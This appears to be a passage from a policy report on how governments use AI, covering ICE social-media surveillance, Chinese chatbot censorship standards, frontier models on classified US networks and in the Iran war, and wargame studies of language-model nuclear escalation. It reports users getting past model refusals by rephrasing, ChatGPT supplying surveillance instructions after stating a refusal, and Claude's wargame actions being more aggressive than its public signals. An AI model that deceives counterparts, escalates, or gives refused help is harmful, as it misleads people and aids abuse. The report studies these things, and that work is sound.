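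ICE has also bought tools to monitor social media. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reported a purchase from Zignal Labs. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) described a contract with Hootsuite that covers image recognition and analysis of old posts.

In December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, revealed documents in which ICE sought real-time monitoring of "all social media activities". Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026) reports that the agency also wanted daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". ICE then hired the contractor Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism*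 (2026).

ICE gave the task of tracking what people write about it to its investigators and its internal affairs office, and justified it as a search for threats. Many companies and public bodies do similar tracking, and a press office might want the same summaries. The documents show what the agency asked for, but they are weaker evidence of what the contractor delivered or whether anyone suffered for a post.

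When asked about records such as facial images and addresses, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told a Senate committee in February 2026, "we don't have a database." An April letter from the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026) quotes this alongside Lyons's earlier assurance that no database was tracking American citizens. Such a denial could be literally true if a contractor held the data, so the contracts are better evidence than the testimony.

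Tech Policy Press reports that ICE's facial recognition app misidentified the same woman twice during a raid, although the agency had called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status.

### Chatbots that keep to the official line

China has unusually detailed rules on what its chatbots may tell people. Under a 2025 national standard, a developer must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions across 31 categories of risk. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and fewer than 5% of the permitted ones, so a developer cannot comply by making a chatbot refuse everything. A companion set of test questions lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

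The 5% rule favours state media in the selection of training data. It could entirely exclude a newspaper that often criticised the Communist Party, while an official newspaper would pass. A model trained on the remaining data may repeat the official account because that data contains little else.

Ryan and colleagues showed four Chinese models and two American ones about 200 images, most of them on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. They asked each model to describe the images and explain their significance in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The Chinese models refused more often or left out sensitive details, and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL showed the clearest signs of censorship. Some still refused when the researchers accessed them through American companies, which suggests that the censorship is partly in the models themselves and may remain when people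 download them.

OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers, while Google's Gemini was the most open. For the Tiananmen images, most models gave similar answers in English but diverged more in Chinese, especially Qwen. Chinese-language training data full of state media could cause this, but so could later training that teaches the model what to avoid. To separate the two, researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on additional state media text and another on the same amount of independent reporting, then compare their answers.

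Governments can also use AI to write for a domestic audience. Anthropic found that an operator working alongside one of the Iranian surveillance units had cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared narratives in advance for the succession to the Supreme Leader. A campaign in Kenya produced batches of exactly 50 posts, many of them praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign reached a real audience or that the government was involved. The Kenyan case may be ordinary political marketing, since the same account also wrote advertisements for shops.

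### Does AI favour autocrats?

AI may make it easier for governments to watch their people by reducing the staff they need. A secret police force needs informers, translators and analysts, who cost money and may sympathise with the people they watch. If AI lets one office do the work of many teams, a poor state can afford surveillance that only a rich one could afford before. Mali's platform, for example, apparently needed only one consultant and a Claude subscription to build.

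Democracies get the same savings. The features that Sania and colleagues found in both democracies and autocracies include the use of administrative records for law enforcement. 404 Media alleges that the United States uses Medicaid data this way, and Mali does so with its biometric registry. Democracies and autocracies differ more in what happens after such use is exposed. American legislators can question the head of ICE in public, whereas Mali's security services have detained opposition figures and journalists.

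A common counter-argument is that surveillance makes people's posts a less reliable guide to what they think. Frightened citizens praise the government or keep quiet, so a model that analyzes their posts overstates public support, and the problem gets worse as the ruler punishes more people. People in China continually invent euphemisms, which gives this argument some support. When a user asked Baidu's chatbot for a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi Jinping, it ended the conversation at once. Chinese engineers compared censoring such requests to a game of Whac-a-Mole.

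But this objection applies mainly to opinions. People can lie about what they think of a president much more easily than they can hide who they call or where they sleep. Fear may therefore make AI a poor substitute for elections and a free press as a way for rulers to learn why people are angry, but AI may still be useful for finding the organisers of a protest.

AI models do not always refuse to help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Hussain sent the public version of ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests for such help, including one for specifications for a network of hidden microphones in a flat. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. Some answers stated a refusal and then supplied the instructions. The requests were not a representative sample, so the result is not a general rate of compliance, but it shows that a user often needed no trick to get help.

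In developers' own cases, users similarly got around refusals. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but built much of their software, because a program that collects user names can look like ordinary web development. It also refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest for the Chinese police student, who then rephrased the request and got the ten names. ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. About two weeks after the refusal, the same user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Contractual bans, such as Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, also depend on the customer having no good alternative. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards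 became too troublesome.

Officials can also reveal their work by using a foreign company's model, because the company may read what they type. OpenAI learned of the 300 operators this way. If security services move their work to models on their own computers, outsiders will learn less from developers and depend more on insiders. The public learned of the Israeli model because an officer gave a lecture and three security sources talked to journalists. A service that replaces most of its analysts with software has fewer people who might disclose what it does.

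## What are classified programmes known to do with frontier models?

Most of the public evidence about frontier models on classified networks comes from the United States, where companies announce their contracts and officials talk to trade reporters. The Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic in 2026 also revealed details that both sides might otherwise have kept private. The evidence is good on which models the agencies have, but much poorer on what the models did in any particular operation.

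### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

A closed model can run on a classified network only if someone installs a copy there. Microsoft did this for American intelligence agencies with a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reports that the work took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Microsoft put the copy in an isolated cloud, on a network that only the US government could reach. The copy could read secret files, but its parameters did not change afterwards, so one officer's questions could not resurface in another's answers.

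A static commercial model contains no classified information, so other software has to find the relevant documents and supply them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a private library that holds only the documents she has clearance to read. It passes the classified reports it finds to a commercial model on secure servers, and the model writes an answer from them. If she asks about spies in China, the system has no information to give her, because her library contains no files on them and the model was not trained on any.

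The Defense Department grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Level 7 covers top secret and other highly sensitive national security information, according to DefenseScoop (2026). A model needs separate approval for each level, and approval can take much longer than installation. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another was simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

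Some developers also supply versions of their models tuned for users with security clearances. Nextgov/FCW reported that Anthropic adapted Claude Gov to handle classified material better, understand intelligence and defence documents, detect more languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data.

Many users reach the model only through another company's software, chiefly Palantir's. Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers military data and helps officers choose targets. Kahn described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software and appearing only in certain places. It worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

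OpenAI could expose Dark Clark because the operators' prompts passed through its computers. On an isolated network, prompts and answers stay on government computers, so the developer learns about them only if the customer tells it or lets its cleared staff look. The developer can influence use only through the contract and what it trained the model to refuse, and it may never find out whether a user got round a refusal. German adds that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. This protects secrets, but unless the agency keeps another log, its own inspectors may be unable to reconstruct what answers an analyst received.

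### The American record from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4 for intelligence agencies went live on 2 May 2024, and a named executive described it to Bloomberg within the week. About 10,000 people could in theory use it. The agencies still had to test and accredit it, so the announcement shows that the model was installed, not that it was in routine use. The public had been able to use GPT-4 for more than a year before the agencies got this version.

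Anthropic followed in November 2024, when SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that customers could use Claude at the secret level through Palantir's platform on Amazon's cloud. Scientific American calls Anthropic the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. This is compatible with Microsoft's earlier start, because Microsoft was serving the intelligence agencies and had no accreditation at launch. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later said it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model".

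In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which agencies were already using. The next month the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, each worth up to $200 million, the same limit as its June agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic said at the time that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks", where it helped defence and intelligence organisations process large amounts of complex data. Official and company statements therefore document the access, but $200 million is only the most the government may spend under each agreement, and "mission workflows" could mean anything from drafting memos to choosing targets.

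The Pentagon's most widely used AI service is unclassified. GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and over a million people had used it by April. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026, with clearance for Level 5 and for work such as planning, logistics and administration. One official told DefenseScoop that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that officials don't always have better tools than the public.

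The first combat operation in the record is the January 2026 raid on Venezuela, in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* repeats press reports that Claude helped with the capture. Those reports appeared about six weeks after the raid, relied on unnamed sources and did not make clear what Claude had done. Summarising or translating intercepted messages and planning a route would all count as help, but they differ greatly in importance.

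By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over whether the company could forbid the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that the dispute led the president to order the government on 27 February to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude from its classified networks.

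On 1 May the department announced agreements for Levels 6 and 7 with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the department gave no dates or prices. Michael said the new suppliers included some offering open-source models, which he called "a new effort here".

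The statement limits the eight companies' technology to "lawful operational use", a phrase quoted by Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). The stated purposes were to combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions. These cover nearly everything a headquarters does, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) concluded that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

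In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, so his ranking of the models deserves less weight than his admission that OpenAI's and xAI's models were now in Maven.

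The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report reprinted by Prensa Libre. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed this on CBS and said the change had not hindered operations. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a military contractor.

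The disclosure lags in this record vary with the kind of use.

| Use | Began | Public learned | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated GPT-4 for intelligence agencies | 2 May 2024 | 7 May 2024 | 5 days | Named executive |
| Claude through Palantir's platform | November 2024 | November 2024 | Days | Company statements |
| Claude Gov | Unknown | June 2025 | Unknown | Company statement |
| Claude in the Venezuela raid | January 2026 | February 2026 | About 6 weeks | Unnamed sources |
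| Claude in the Iran war | About 28 February 2026 | Early March 2026 | Under a week | Unnamed sources, then an article citing a named official |

These lags are short, but they cannot be taken as typical of classified use, because the table omits undisclosed uses, whose lags are still growing. The two wartime uses also came out during a bitter public dispute, which gave the supplier, the customer and their allies more reason to talk to reporters than they would have had if both sides had been satisfied.

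### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026, one day after the president's order. Accounts of the war often don't distinguish what Maven did from what Claude did.

Maven is the older and larger system. The Pentagon started it in 2017, mainly to recognise objects in drone video, and it could suggest targets long before it contained a language model. According to McNamee's summary, sources told the Washington Post that in Iran Maven used a vast amount of classified data to provide targets in real time and rank them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that it produced roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and they cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

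Claude was one component of Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise those first 1,000 targets. They cite the Washington Post for this, so their account is not independent confirmation. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, cites separate CBS News sources for the basic fact that the military used Claude in the war. The best support comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran.

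There is therefore good evidence that American forces used Claude in the war, but it is unknown how much of the target list depended on it. Claude could have picked sites out of intelligence reports and argued for how to rank them, or it could have summarised choices that other software and officers had already made. The figure of 1,000 targets is consistent with either possibility.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may not know how classified programmes use Claude. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei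 as saying that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He has an obvious interest in not knowing, but his answer is also what one would expect, since the prompts and answers were on the government's computers.

"A human makes the final decision" can describe very different amounts of human judgement. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers shared the checking equally and worked without a break, each target would get about 72 minutes of one officer's time, or about seven minutes if there were only five officers. The number of people who checked the list in Iran is not public, and that number matters more than whether a human nominally approved each strike.

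Checking also has to be good enough to catch the model's mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test mostly measures what a model remembers, so a model that reads facts from retrieved documents should do better. But retrieval does not help if the document is out of date, and the officials blamed out-of-date intelligence for what happened at Minab.

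Current policy favours speed over checking. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum in June repeated the one-month target. Intelligence agencies got GPT-4 more than a year after the public did. If agencies met this target, that delay would shrink to a few weeks. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that anyone can find a model's weaknesses in that time, and point out that the memorandum named no office to look for them.

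### Training models on secrets

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had only read such data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. An approved data centre would hold a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon would first run trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It is not publicly known whether the training has begun.

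Training on classified data could teach a model patterns that no single retrieved document contains, such as how a particular army behaves before it moves. But it would also put secrets into the model's parameters. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole department shared one such model, its answers might reveal information to people not cleared to see it. The government could train a separate copy for each group of cleared users, but every copy would cost money and contain less information.

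A military copy of this kind would be a hidden model if the government kept its existence secret. It would probably differ from the public version more in its knowledge than in its reasoning ability. At least one intelligence service had already trained a model on secret data. Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic was trained partly on intercepted conversations.

The Pentagon also plans to test AI for deciding what is secret. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an October memorandum that orders a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that automates classification. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. The department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, and its officials admit that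 they often classify too much, so the public might benefit from faster and more consistent decisions. But the software could also let the department classify more material, and do it faster. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models it would use.

### China, Israel, Britain and Russia

The main evidence about the Chinese military's language models comes from the tenders it publishes, which are only some of the total. For *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen tenders from that year by People's Liberation Army (PLA) bodies that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier, an unnamed American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and connected organisations. That count comes from a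 rival government and covers a wider set of buyers than the Reuters count.

A tender proves that a unit wanted something and could describe it, but not that a supplier delivered it or that soldiers found it useful. The published notices also omit the most sensitive purchases, much as American inventories omit the NSA. Researchers at CSET counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, but the count includes drones, cameras and data services as well as language models.

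Research papers provide a little more evidence. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama to answer military questions, calling the result ChatBIT. The model was small by the standards of the time, so the paper is better evidence of interest than of capability.

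The evidence of how much Israel's military uses commercial AI is unusually direct. *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war* (Associated Press, 2025) reports, from internal company information, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack of 7 October 2023. The figure includes tools for transcribing and translating speech, and a large multiple is easier to reach from a low starting point. It still shows that the military adopted commercial AI very quickly once the war began, through an ordinary cloud provider.

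Little is known about British programmes beyond their infrastructure. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for its own secure cloud. A language model would be installed on such a system, but the contract does not show that this has happened. An article in The Stack about Microsoft's service for American spies suggested in its headline that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was not very enthusiastic about the technology.

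The best-attested Russian case comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for searching the infected computer. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The attackers reached the model through a public hosting service, so they were secretly using a tool that was available to anyone. Most other public evidence of Russian military AI concerns drones that recognise targets visually.

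### American covert propaganda

No public source documents an American agency using a frontier model to run covert propaganda. The closest evidence is Special Operations Command's request for software to influence foreign audiences, which shows only that the command wanted such software.

The value of this silence depends on how likely such a programme would be to come to light. Let p be the probability that one gave to the programme's existence before looking for evidence, and d the chance that a real programme would have become public by now. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

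p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p).

Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a programme existed, and thought a real one had an 80% chance of being exposed by now, should lower the first estimate to 17% given that none has been exposed. If the chance of exposure was only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

An American precedent suggests that recent operations are unlikely to have been disclosed yet. In June 2024, Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign had begun in spring 2020, about four years earlier. An operation that started using a language model in 2024 and stayed secret for as long would become public in 2028. One case cannot establish a typical lag, and disclosure could come sooner for models used outside military networks, where AI developers can detect some uses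 that social media platforms miss.

Silence is not evidence that such a programme exists, either. Even if the programme had no chance of exposure, silence would leave the probability in the formula at its starting value of 50%. Raising it would take positive evidence, such as an invoice, a witness, or a set of accounts that investigators could trace to an American contractor.

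## What have governments and researchers learned from AI in wargames?

Armed forces have said more about AI in wargames than about AI in operations, though they rarely publish what they learn from the games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides wargames into those that train people and those that try to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. Games are most useful where experience is scarce. No two states have fought each other with nuclear weapons, so planners who want to know how leaders might behave in such a war have to put people in an invented crisis, watch what they do and ask them afterwards why.

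In a wargame, one team usually plays its own country ("blue"), another plays the enemy ("red"), and umpires decide the results of their moves. AI can act as a player, an umpire, or an analyst who suggests plans or studies the record after the game. A biased umpire distorts the outcome for everyone, not just one side's behaviour as a biased player does, and may be harder to notice.

### Programmes in the United States and China

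The best-documented programme is WarMatrix, which the US Air Force built for planning and umpiring wargames. *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports that an Air Force official described the concept at a conference in January 2026. The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a wargame two months later, so the public could learn of it before it was in use.

The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a set of briefing slides, describes a system in which players can state their intentions in ordinary language and software checks whether the plan is physically feasible. An older simulation program, AFSIM, then calculates the result of each engagement, so a language model does not decide whether a missile hits. The slides say a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months and claim that WarMatrix cuts the time needed to develop games and war plans by 70% to 80%, though the faster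 plans may not be better. In August the software company Code Metal announced an $80 million contract to develop the system, according to Intelligence Community News' *Code Metal secures DoW contract*.

More than 150 people took part in the first WarMatrix game, which ended on 27 March. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) reports that the game produced insights for the service's secretary and chief of staff, but the Air Force did not publish those insights, who won or what the AI recommended. The slides also describe plans for a "User vs AI" mode and for versions on secret and top secret networks and for special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions. They list OpenAI in the project's "community of interest", but this does not show that WarMatrix contains an OpenAI model.

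In November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for wargame systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play against one another, against people or alongside them (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI*). On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who leads the service's studies and analysis, said it would use AI on both the friendly (blue) and enemy (red) sides. He also hoped to build personas of individual commanders, according to Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*. China is especially hard to imitate because it has not recently fought a major war that American analysts could observe.

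An experiment at George Mason University's National Security Institute shows that even a country with a long recent record is hard to imitate. In November 2025, ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a crisis that began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. It also invented a legal justification that the allies struggled to answer in public.

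Experts on Russia recognised these methods but found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or acted out of anger or wounded pride. This restraint was largely a result of the researchers' instructions, which told the AI to count the risk of escalation against each option and said almost nothing about President Putin's temperament.

The Marine Corps' online "Mindgame" tournament is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, civilian officials and contractors will play against an AI opponent in simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups. The company Strategy Robot built the opponent with techniques from game theory, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). A language model is used only as an analyst that answers players' questions about their mistakes, so findings about how language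 models escalate may not apply to the opponent.

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finds technology for American intelligence agencies, have used language models in all three jobs. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unclassified game from April 2025 in which six people chose AI assistants with personalities such as "Pacifist", "Aggressor" and "Tactician". Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Six whole-number answers could not produce either figure, so probably only four of the six players filled in the survey. The CIA's journal published the account eight months after the game.

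Public evidence about Chinese military simulations comes mainly from research papers and press reports about them. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post described a paper by researchers at a college of China's National Defence University, who had put an AI "commander" in charge of forces in computer wargames. They confined the AI to the laboratory. Reuters' 2025 investigation of DeepSeek in Chinese military research mentioned a system at Xi'an Technological University that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task its developers said would take human planners 48 hours. These papers show what Chinese researchers are trying to build, but not whether commanders use it or what the army has learned from its own games.

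### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Academic researchers do publish their results, and many are alarming. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five off-the-shelf language models play invented nations. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden and sometimes nuclear escalation. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, noted that few simulations had looked at language models in this role.

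*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with AI-simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

Payne argued in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that studies of this kind were too short or too simple to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. He built a longer game between two invented nuclear superpowers, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

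Every turn had three steps. In the reflection step, a model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. In the forecast step, it predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was. In the decision step, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's move.

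The models picked their actions from a menu of 30, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale that ended at 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom worked as intended, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

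Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. The most accommodating action any model chose in the tournament was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

Payne could measure deception because the game separated signals from actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. Its opponents did not adjust, even though they had this record in their memory of the game.

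The models behaved very differently when the scenario set a time limit. These are their wins and losses, leaving out games against themselves:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing, and its opponents exploited its caution. When it played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game. A safety test without a time limit would have made this model look restrained. However, the deadlines came with different stories, such as a struggle for a regime's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

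### Did the model or the game cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report a game that went quite differently. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and could make any move they could describe. In the first version, the players held nuclear demonstrations but ended the crisis without going to war. In the second, one of the states, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players neither went to war nor held demonstrations. Then League and Dawson ordered Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

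League and Dawson therefore suspect that the goals of the game cause the escalation. Payne's records give this some support. Claude explained one nuclear threat by pointing to its role as the aggressor and to the scenario's warning that "this opportunity may not come again". A human player who read the same briefing might also have concluded that the organisers wanted a fight. The restraint of George Mason's ChatGPT also fits this explanation, since it had instructions to take the risks of escalation into account.

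Panda and Reddie blame the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and strategists have written much less about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing it. Officials express their doubts in private, where developers can't collect them, so a model trained on the public record would misrepresent how leaders think. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, explains why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended, according to the notes to Schneider and McSpadden's podcast *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (2026).

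Payne's other possible explanation for the differences between models is their training. Developers train a model on people's ratings of its responses, and raters may prefer peaceful answers. He suspects that this gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint that only the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he cannot test this without access to OpenAI's training data.

These explanations are compatible. An order to win may lead the model to apply what it learned from books on deterrence, and later training may determine how much pressure that takes.

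League and Dawson ran too few games to settle the matter, as they say. Suppose they had run three games with the order to win and three without it, and the players had used nuclear weapons in every game with the order and in none without it. If the order made no difference and three of the six games were going to end in nuclear use anyway, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. That result would be a reason to run more games, but hardly enough to overturn a larger study.

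Running the same game more times would not explain why Payne's results were so different, because his game both set goals and offered a fixed menu of moves.

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| Players can make any move | League and Dawson: a way out of the crisis | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| Players choose from a menu | Not tested in these two studies | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

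League and Dawson propose filling all four boxes using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, which would take a few hundred runs. Even then, the results would describe only that model. Any bias it has would be the same in every run, so more runs would measure its behavior more precisely without showing that it is biased. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare the model with other models, with people or with a calculated best strategy.

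### Two larger tests from August 2026

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, comes closest to testing the empty box. The paper is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and did not tell the models to win. In the escalation scenarios, a model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and recommended one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put every prompt to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

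No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. This seems to contradict Payne's 95%, but his figure counts games and theirs counts single answers. A game in his tournament had about 16 turns, and so about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

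1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%.

A model that looks safe when judged on single answers can therefore look dangerous over a whole crisis. Payne's models were still far more warlike than this calculation would predict, so the goals, the opponents or the length of the game must also have contributed.

The answers also varied between runs. Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. For 24% of all escalation prompts (42% for DeepSeek), the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Researchers who ask each question only once could report either answer as the model's recommendation.

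The models' choices depended more on which country they advised than on how the prompt was worded. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The developer's nationality explained little of the difference between models, as the most escalatory model, GLM, and the least escalatory, ERNIE, are both Chinese.

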